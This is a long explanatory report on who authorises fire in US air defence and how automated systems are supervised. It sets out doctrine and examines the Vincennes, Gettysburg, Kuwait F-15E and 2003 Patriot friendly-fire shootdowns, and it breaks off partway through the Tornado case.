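# Automated and AI-assisted air defence: who authorises fire, and what happens when that chain is disrupted

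## How an air defence engagement is authorised

Air defence aims to stop aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets. A ground-based system has a radar to find objects in the sky, a control post where a small crew follows them on screens, and launchers or guns. Computers have long joined radar returns into tracks, estimated where each object is heading, ranked the threats and proposed a weapon. Some systems can also fire without anyone pressing a button. The technical ability to fire is separate from the authority to fire, which armed forces give to a few senior commanders. These commanders delegate parts of that authority to crews under written rules. Armed forces control it this way because a mistaken hit cannot be undone, and the defenders' own aircraft, and sometimes airliners, fly in the same sky as the enemy's.

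The authorisation chain is the series of people and posts, from the senior commander to the crew, through which permission to fire passes. The U.S. Army (2020) set out its own chain in the field manual FM 3-01 in December 2020. The Army calls this the "kill chain", meaning the linked commanders who can authorise an engagement, though elsewhere the phrase usually means the technical steps from finding a target to destroying it. The U.S. Army (2025) issued a new edition in August 2025. Two researchers in Shanghai, Zhang and Yu (2026), compared the editions in *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* and found that the new one puts much more weight on distributed and networked operations. That shift could well change who holds which authority, so the 2020 rules are best read as the basic design and not as current orders.

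### One contact, from radar to launch

One example is a Patriot battery guarding an airfield. Patriot is a mobile missile system used against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. A battery has one radar and normally six launchers. Three soldiers can run its control station: a fire control officer who also handles identification, an operator who controls the weapons and watches the screen, and an officer who keeps the data links working.

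Before anyone decides whether to fire, the radar detects an object coming towards the field, and software links its successive positions into a track. The battery sends the track to its battalion, whose control post combines it with reports from other radars. This produces the air picture, a display of tracked aircraft and missiles that units share over a network.

The U.S. Army divides the next task, working out what the object is, into three parts. Classification establishes the type of object, such as a cruise missile. Discrimination separates real weapons from decoys. Identification establishes whether the object is friendly, neutral or hostile. The power to make that last decision, called identification authority, normally stays with the highest headquarters able to manage the battle. The battery reports what its own sensors have found to higher headquarters.

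Positive identification relies on observing an object's appearance, its electronic emissions, or its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Procedural identification relies on where and how the object flies. Planners set aside routes, heights and times for friendly traffic, and an aircraft that keeps to them is probably friendly. Staffs usually combine the two kinds of evidence and then apply the hostile criteria, a list of conditions under which they may declare an object an enemy. An aircraft may meet these criteria by starting an attack, appearing to take up an attack posture, or failing to give the right friendly code. The criteria leave plenty of room for error, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to give the code.

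Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their flight path is distinctive, and the Army generally treats them as hostile on that basis. Aircraft, drones and cruise missiles can all fly in similar ways. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, can fly like either a ballistic missile or an aircraft.

If the ruling is "hostile", the battalion's control post works out what the object threatens and when it will arrive, and assigns a battery to deal with it. The battery's control station then works out which launcher and type of missile to use, and when to fire.

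A crew needs permission to fire on a given target, and the power to grant it is called engagement authority. For an aircraft or a cruise missile, that authority usually lies with a regional or sector air defence commander in another headquarters. If the commander agrees, the order "engage" goes down to the battery, where an operator launches an interceptor.

A superior can still intervene after launch with one of two orders. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against that target but lets missiles already in the air fly on. Commanders mostly use it to keep two batteries from shooting at the same target. "Hold fire", the emergency order, stops all firing, and the crew must also prevent missiles in flight from hitting if that is technically possible. It can be possible with Patriot, because the battery's radar supports the missile all the way to the target and the operator can destroy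 the missile after launch. A Stinger, the small missile that short-range units use, homes by itself after launch, so the decision to fire it is in practice final.

If nobody aborts, the crew assesses the result and fires again if the target has survived and there is time.

### Command of the unit and control of its fire

All engagement authority in a theatre of war starts with the joint force commander, who commands every US service there and approves the rules of engagement. Under the services' common doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the joint force commander normally appoints an area air defence commander to run the defensive battle. (The Joint Chiefs revised the publication in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) The post goes to the component commander with most of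 the air defence forces and the communications to direct them. This is typically the head of the air component, who usually also controls the use of the airspace. In a large theatre, the area air defence commander appoints regional commanders, and sector commanders under them. The chain then runs down through the Army's air defence battalion and battery to the crew at the control station or the launcher.

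This line is separate from the Army's ordinary line of command. Army officers command Army air defence units and cannot delegate that command to anyone outside the Army. They train the soldiers, place and supply the launchers, and answer for the mission. But the area air defence commander controls the firing, because the missiles fly through airspace that the whole force shares. This is reasonable, since the headquarters that planned the day's flights is far better placed than a battery to know whose aircraft is overhead. However, it means that a battalion commander who is responsible for defending an airfield normally cannot decide alone to fire at an approaching aircraft.

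The U.S. Army concedes that the split "can appear problematic" and answers with the principle of unity of effort, which is more a goal than a method. In practice, Army air defence brigades send a fire control officer and two assistants to sit beside the commander who holds engagement authority. The team may be stationed in an air operations centre, in a radar aircraft or aboard a warship. It works around the clock, watching the joint air picture, helping to protect friendly aircraft and transmitting engagement orders. Normally the orders go straight from this officer to the battalion, or to a battery operating alone, without passing through brigade headquarters. This saves time, but it also makes a battalion's permission to fire at aircraft depend heavily on one small team and its radio and data links.

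A commander who delegates authority down this chain remains accountable for what subordinates do with it.

In a coalition, American rules on who may fire do not always bind an American crew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct US commanders in a multinational force to follow that force's doctrine where the United States has ratified it, and to follow other allied procedures where applicable and consistent with US law. For a battery under NATO command, the alliance's current publication on air operations is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (February 2026).

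### Standing rules and orders of the moment

Commanders control fire partly by deciding case by case, which Army doctrine calls positive control, and partly by setting rules beforehand, which it calls procedural control. Positive control depends on tracking and identifying aircraft electronically as they fly, and commanders exercise it through fire control orders such as "engage" and "hold fire". A unit ordered to "cover" prepares to engage a target that another unit is already handling, or one that may become dangerous later. The "engage hold" order applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, a longer-range system against ballistic missiles, and keeps a battery in automatic mode from firing at a particular target on its own.

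The best-known standing rule is the weapons control status, which the area air defence commander or a delegate declares for a particular area and time. Under *weapons hold*, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

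Crews may not fire at an unidentified object under weapons tight, but they may under weapons free. Because crews meet unidentified objects all the time, a one-word change on the radio can determine whether they may fire at any of them. Commanders can limit the effect by applying a status to one type of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft, so a battery may be under weapons free for one kind of threat but not for another.

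An air defence warning accompanies the control status. It is white when attack is improbable, yellow when attack is probable, and red when attack is imminent or under way. A subordinate commander may raise the warning for a region or sector but may not lower it. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area commander or a qualified regional or sector commander may delegate authority over the warnings, control statuses and fire control orders down to the tactical level.

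Commanders at every level must do whatever is necessary to protect their own forces and equipment against air or missile attack, and no control status removes their right to do so. A crew can therefore fire in self-defence without authorisation from further up the chain. The safeguard is that the attack must be real, but the crew judges this from the same screens, and with the same room for error, as everything else. An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar clearly justifies self-defence. If the system wrongly classifies another object as such a missile, the case for firing looks the same to the crew.

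### How much time there is to ask

Every relay in the chain costs seconds. The following example is invented, and its figures describe no real system.

A radar detects a missile 30 km from the site it is flying towards. The defenders have to hit it at least 5 km out, with an interceptor that leaves the site at 750 metres per second. Forming a track takes 15 seconds. Everything flies straight and at constant speed. If the missile's speed is *v* metres per second, the seconds left for people are

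(30,000 − 5,000) / *v* − 15 − 5,000 / 750.

The last term is the interceptor's own flight time, which the crew must also allow for.

| | Missile at 250 m/s | Missile at 750 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 30 km to 5 km | 100 s | 33 s |
| Forming the track | 15 s | 15 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 7 s | 7 s |
| Left for identification and permission | about 78 s | about 12 s |
| Complete relays at 10 s each | 7 | 1 |

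Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time people have to decide by a factor of more than six, because tracking the missile and flying the interceptor to it take as long as before. With the slower missile, a battery could ask its battalion, which could ask the sector, and the battery would get the answer with time to spare. With the faster one, there is time for only a single exchange, with about two seconds left for anything else.

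Late detection also reduces the time available. If hills hide the slower missile until it is 15 km away, 18 seconds remain instead of 78. The faster missile, first detected at that distance, could not be stopped at 5 km even if the crew needed no permission to fire. Allowing for a second shot takes time too. If the crew needs 5 seconds to judge whether the first interceptor has missed before firing again, it has about 63 of the original 78 seconds before it must launch the first interceptor at the slower missile. Against the faster missile, it would have to launch the first interceptor 3 seconds after detection, before it has a track.

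The U.S. Army adjusts to such pressures by changing the mode of control. In the centralised mode, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement, which gives friendly aircraft the most protection. In the decentralised mode, the fire unit engages under the rules while the higher headquarters monitors it and intervenes only by exception, for example to stop fire on a friendly aircraft or to keep two units from engaging the same target. This lets units fire more shots in time.

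The level of command that authorises fire therefore varies with the threat. For aircraft and cruise missiles, authority typically remains with the regional or sector commander. For ballistic missiles and small drones, commanders commonly delegate it to the battalion or below. If aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arrive together in large numbers, which the Army expects in a major war, the area air defence commander may also delegate authority over aircraft and cruise missiles in a given area to a battalion, or to a battery operating alone. Requests to fire can queue up when a single headquarters has to approve every shot. According to the Army, decentralising makes the defence more effective as the number of attackers grows, but it may raise the risk of hitting friendly aircraft.

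Short-range units are at the far end of this scale. The Avenger, a vehicle with eight Stinger missiles and a heavy machine gun, defends against helicopters, drones and low-flying aircraft. These may appear suddenly from behind terrain, much closer than in the invented example, leaving no time to ask higher command for permission to fire. The leader of an Avenger team therefore holds both identification and engagement authority for helicopters and the smaller classes of drone, and Avenger platoons are generally outside the kill chain altogether. They fire under procedural control, relying on the weapons control status and their own identification of the target, often by eye. This makes the delegation less risky, since the person who would shoot is also the one best placed to recognise the target.

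The same reasoning applies to the guns that protect bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, though there the base commander holds the authority and the gun platoon's leader carries out the engagements. The U.S. Air Force likewise notes that authority for point defence, including defence against small drones, often goes to the individual services.

Lower-level units that can authorise fire must rely on preparation. Planners use the airspace plan to keep friendly aircraft out of the way, and a higher headquarters may still impose control if a short-range unit's fire would enter a restricted zone. Authority to engage fixed-wing aircraft normally stays at regional or sector level and passes to Avenger team leaders only when heavy attacks are imminent.

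### In the loop and on the loop

Modes of control divide decisions among people. Debates about automated weapons use two other terms to describe how a crew divides decisions with its own equipment. A person is *in the loop* if the system fires only when that person approves, and *on the loop* if it fires unless that person stops it. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents a launch in the first case and allows it in the second.

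The nearest equivalents in U.S. Army doctrine are the manual and automatic modes of its missile batteries. In manual mode, the operator either confirms an engagement the computer recommends or picks the target unaided. Crews must use manual mode against aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, a rule the Army says is meant to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, they may use either mode but typically use automatic, in which the system evaluates and prioritises the threat, decides when to fire and carries out the engagement, though the operator can override it.

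The manual is not quite consistent about what the operator must do in automatic mode. In the battery chapter, the operator can only override the system, which is on the loop. In the battalion chapter, the operator validates engagements even in automatic mode, which sounds closer to in the loop, although the same passage describes the system starting the engagement by itself. This matters because a crew that believes it must validate each shot may watch the screen differently from one that knows the missile will launch unless someone objects. Patriot's automatic mode came under hard scrutiny after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

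How centrally a battery is controlled is independent of how automated it is. A battery under strict centralised control may have an automatic mode available against ballistic missiles, while a crew that has lost all contact with its superiors may be operating its system entirely manually.

### A crew cut off from command

The Army's air defence manual calls a firing unit "autonomous" when it has lost all voice, data link and text chat communication with its higher tactical headquarters. The term refers to the crew's isolation, whatever the weapon's level of automation. It can be misunderstood because, in writing about artificial intelligence, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a person.

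A lost-contact rule is the standing instruction on whether a crew that has lost contact may fire or must hold fire. Under the American rule, the commander of the fire unit takes full responsibility for the weapons and may engage hostile targets, within the rules of engagement, the weapons control status and any other directives already received. This responsibility covers "actions or inactions", so the commander answers both for hitting an aircraft by mistake and for failing to stop a bomber.

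When a crew loses its link to headquarters, its freedom to fire depends on the weapons control status in force at the time. Under weapons hold, it can fire only in self-defence, because no one can order it to fire for any other reason. Under weapons tight, it may fire at hostile targets but will largely have to identify them itself. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it cannot identify as friendly, but it has lost the shared air picture that would have shown it many friendly aircraft. No one can tell the crew if the status changes, so it may keep following an order that headquarters has withdrawn.

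A Patriot battery can also be partly isolated. If it deploys without its battalion, it can receive the joint air picture over Link 16, the services' common data link, but can transmit on it only if it brings an additional control unit. The U.S. Army warns that a battery in this state has to work from procedural rules and runs a higher risk of hitting friendly aircraft. To avoid this, units plan four layers of communication (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), with backups that do not rely on the primary system.

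A force that adopts the permissive rule accepts more danger to friendly and civilian aircraft so that an enemy cannot stop a battery from firing just by cutting its communications. Iran's air defence had the opposite rule in January 2020, when a crew that could not reach its command was supposed to hold its fire.

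## Mistaken shootdowns by two US cruisers and Kuwaiti air defences

Crews also make fatal mistakes while in full contact with their superiors. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain believed that a fighter was coming to attack him and turned the firing key himself, with an admiral's agreement. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly since take-off.

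### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's combined system of radar, computers and missiles for defending ships against air attack. The radar could follow many objects at once, and the computers recorded each object's track, shared it with other ships and controlled the missiles. In the ship's combat information centre, each operator had a small readout of the course, speed, altitude and IFF replies of one selected track. The captain and senior officers sat before four large screens, which showed the tracks as symbols on a map. In 1988 those screens could not show altitude in real time, and Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type or even its size.

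Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that they conflicted on nearly every important point.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate *Stark* in 1987, the Navy reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had also issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet in a single week that July,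 at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air traffic control centre in Oman.

That morning the *Vincennes* was also fighting Iranian gunboats. When one of its two main guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots so the other could fire, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre.

Flight 655 took off at 10:17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late. The table gives distances from the ship in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

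| Time | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | New contact from Bandar Abbas, sending an IFF code that civil aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code associated with F-14s |
| 10:21 | 28 | About 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells the admiral that an F-14 is approaching |
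| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire and has a fire control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 feet, climbing | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship launches two missiles |

The missiles hit at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship. The airliner was still inside its assigned air corridor.

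The F-14 report began with a mistake about IFF. Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes. Military and civil aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a single Mode III code throughout its flight, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate IFF unit. He had selected the airliner as it left the airfield, but the area from which the unit accepted replies did not move with the selected track and stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

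Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. By then "F-14" had gone out over the ship's internal voice circuits, and someone had attached that label to the track on the large screen. The screen showed the officers the wrong identity but not the altitude, which might have made them doubt it.

Reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began warning that it was descending and speeding up. He repeated the warning whenever the circuit was free, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The captain's chief adviser on air defence, sitting next to him, passed the warnings on without checking them against the readout on his own console. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

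Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it on the gunboats. He relied on his adviser, an experienced officer who was also coordinating air defence for the ship and the wider force and acting as radio link to the admiral. Another officer, the ship's own air defence coordinator, might have caught the error, but he had not finished qualifying for the post.

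Rogers did consult a superior officer. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, his crew told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the US task force from a ship in Bahrain, that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link to the *Vincennes*, so he could judge only by what its crew told him. At about the same time, an officer in the combat information centre jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. At 20 miles he sensibly held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. At 10 miles he felt he could wait no longer.

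The aircraft did not answer the radio warnings, and the crew took its silence as a further sign of hostility. The *Vincennes* sent most of the warnings on a military distress frequency, addressing the aircraft as an Iranian fighter, and the rest on the civil distress frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with two control centres, was probably not listening to the civil frequency. He also found that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The crew never tried the air traffic control frequencies, where Snopes notes that a civilian pilot would have been most likely to respond.

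Two men on the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, recalled having correctly identified the contact as a "Haj flight", the crews' nickname for this regular Iran Air service. They also recalled telling the officer directing the ship's response, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and partly because he rated the F-14 as a poor weapon against ships. An observer described people yelling about a commercial aircraft in the *Sides*' combat information centre. The *Sides* had come under Rogers's tactical control minutes earlier, but Fogarty's published timeline records no message telling Rogers of these doubts.

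### How far stress explains it

The tapes and testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the tactical information coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously altered what he saw to fit that belief. Fatigue and the noise of battle would have made this more likely. Fogarty adopted the idea cautiously, writing that stress and distortion of data "may have played a major role".

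The explanation is plausible but hard to test. The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty offered simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have called out only the falling distance and been misheard as giving altitudes, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his readout. Memory was also a problem. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Three others on watch supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted whether they had all reached that conclusion independently.

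Stress might explain why one operator was wrong, but it explains less well why nobody corrected him. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, made this point in his endorsement of Fogarty's report. A quick look at the console would have shown the adviser that the aircraft was climbing. Crist thought the false report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and gave the adviser a letter of censure.

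Crowe disagreed, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Crowe thought none of the errors decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying straight at him and did not answer. Even at 13,000 feet, an aircraft could have attacked within the remaining distance. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, whose gunboats had started the fight and whose controllers had let an airliner fly into it.

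Crowe had a stake in the matter because he had given the public the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the plane was diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles per hour, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor and flying more slowly.

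Crowe was right that no single correction would have proved the aircraft harmless, since an attacker can climb, use a civil code or follow an air corridor. But he considered the errors one at a time. A captain who knew that the aircraft had climbed steadily, had never sent a military code and was inside an airline corridor would have faced a different decision, especially since the list in his combat information centre included a scheduled flight that was running late. Fogarty partly agreed, writing that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the Aegis computers showed. He still judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and recommended no discipline for anyone.

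### The Gettysburg and the returning fighters

The *Vincennes* crew misreported correct information from their equipment. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired on two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. This time the equipment itself was unreliable, and the people on watch did not know it. The two men in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. Another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

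The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that people on watch keep speaking up when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

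CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, explains that the *Gettysburg* was the air defence commander for the group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, so the ship that made the mistake was also directing the other ships' air defence. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It took no part in planning the group's first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea.

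The ship's IFF had been failing on and off. It sometimes displayed old replies, did not show replies in the military Mode 5, or failed to match a reply to the right track. Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft report their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it went down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown, but with the IFF faulty, a missing reply was almost no evidence that an aircraft was not friendly.

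The plan for the night made things worse. The air defence briefing had not received full approval or reached every unit. When the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, the group switched some of its strike aircraft to defence. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to object. Later, people on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had cut back the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was having problems. The group was in real danger, however, and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to the Navy findings printed in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

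The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. "Hold fire", the emergency order described earlier for Army batteries, is meant for this situation, but it works only if someone gives it and the crew hears it.

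The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

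The *Gettysburg* investigators were stricter than those of 1988. Crowe had asked whether Rogers acted responsibly "given what was in his mind at the time". The later investigators judged the captain against all the information available to him, including what his team had failed to tell him. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, since the correct altitude was on a console beside him. The later standard seems better for judging a ship's whole system of command, though it is harsh on a captain who has only seconds to act and must do so through other people.

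The Navy found that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Less is known about the third case, which happened during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. The aircraft went down just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Kuwaiti defence ministry had reported the losses earlier that day.

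"Air defences" could mean missile batteries on the ground, fighters or both. According to press reports, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on the American jets. CENTCOM's statement does not confirm those reports or a later claim by Iranian pilots about the episode. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published investigation findings.

It matters who fired because a fighter pilot can sometimes get close enough in daylight to recognise an aircraft by eye, which a missile battery's crew usually cannot do. However, many air-to-air missiles can be launched from much further away. Whoever fired, the loss of three jets together looks more like one wrong belief acted on repeatedly than three separate misjudgements.

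Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) argues that the losses would probably not have happened if IBCS had been in place. IBCS is a US command network that combines data from many radars into one air picture and links them to different kinds of launcher. The article's conclusion is confident given that the cause of the incident is still unpublished. A better shared picture could well have helped if a battery crew fired, but if a fighter pilot fired, it would have helped only if the American jets' identities had reached his cockpit in time.

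The problem also arises within a single country's forces. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a CENTCOM statement quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### What another person could have caught

The false report aboard the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was descending was the easiest error to catch. Anyone could have corrected it by selecting the track and reading one number, and the 20 to 30 seconds between the first such report and the decision to fire were long enough to do so. That person would have had to believe the computer over an insistent colleague, whereas the usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

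The mistaken IFF code would have been harder to catch. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got the right answer, but still believed it was an F-14. A second supervisor looking at the same unit would have seen the same military code, and to catch the error would have had to know that the unit was still accepting replies from the airfield. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the unit follow the selected track automatically, which seems more dependable than adding a second supervisor.

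Another layer of approval would have done little to prevent the shootdown. Rogers had already asked an admiral, who agreed because everything he knew came from the *Vincennes*. Another headquarters relying on the same radio reports would probably have agreed too. Consulting the officers on the *Sides* would have been more useful, because they had their own radar and were not under attack from gunboats. Even then, Rogers would have had to weigh their opinion against his own crew's while the aircraft closed at about six miles a minute.

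On the *Gettysburg*, a check at the moment of firing might have saved the first jet, since others in the group had information showing that it was friendly. A check at the earlier change of watch would have been more reliable, because if the new operators had asked whether the IFF was working, they would have known not to trust a missing reply. To save the second jet, the staff needed only to act on what they were already seeing and hearing, but they had barely a minute between the shots.

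In Kuwait, a call to the Americans controlling the F-15Es could have identified the aircraft, if whoever fired had a working channel to those controllers, had time to use it and was unsure enough to ask.

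## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the supervision of automation

Officers aboard the *Vincennes* believed a colleague over computers that had the aircraft's altitude right. US Army crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot's software twice reported a nonexistent enemy missile, and soldiers whom the Army had taught to trust the software acted on the report. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

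People were supervising the weapon both times. Armed forces usually cite human supervision as the safeguard against automated fire, so it matters why supervision failed here and whether better training could have made it work.

### Where the automatic mode came from

Much of the public information on the human side of these losses comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. He began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and after the shootdowns he led the Army's effort to make its operators more vigilant. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two quite different modes of operation: semi-automatic (the manual mode described earlier), with the operator in the loop, and automatic, with the operator on the loop.

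Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step up from Hawk, the Army's previous missile system of this kind, but its automatic mode was a bigger change. Hawley asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where the automatic mode's engagement logic came from, and the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American system against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up under an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union.

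The claim rests on one remembered conversation, but it would explain a good deal. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it to fire, the computer controlled the engagement. There was little friendly traffic at that height, and in a nuclear war few people would have worried about a wasted shot. Patriot works much lower, in airspace with many friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Yet its automatic mode was still close to all or nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

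In early studies, Hawley and his colleagues found this logic too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it coped badly with unusual or unclear situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability against ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because the steps were too fast and too complex for a person to approve one by one. Analysts have disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft and in 1992 wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then cut operator training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

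### The Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 02:48 local time, at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board that investigated.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen marked an object coming directly towards them as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Patriot's software assigns that label by checking an object's flight, and whether it lacks an IFF reply, against stored criteria. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them.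 The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The label also affected who had to give permission to fire. According to a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Firing at an unknown aircraft would therefore not have been the crew's job. Once the software classified the same object as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire at once without asking anyone.

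The crew queried the track by IFF, got no reply and launched. The British board estimated that they had about one minute to decide. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the interceptor's flight. The board noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats but not false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if a missile is real, a crew that waits may lose its radar and be killed.

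#### Why nobody recognised the aircraft

Coalition aircraft over Iraq used two IFF modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could query Mode 4, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But it found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. Ground crew had tested the set before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit might not display. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

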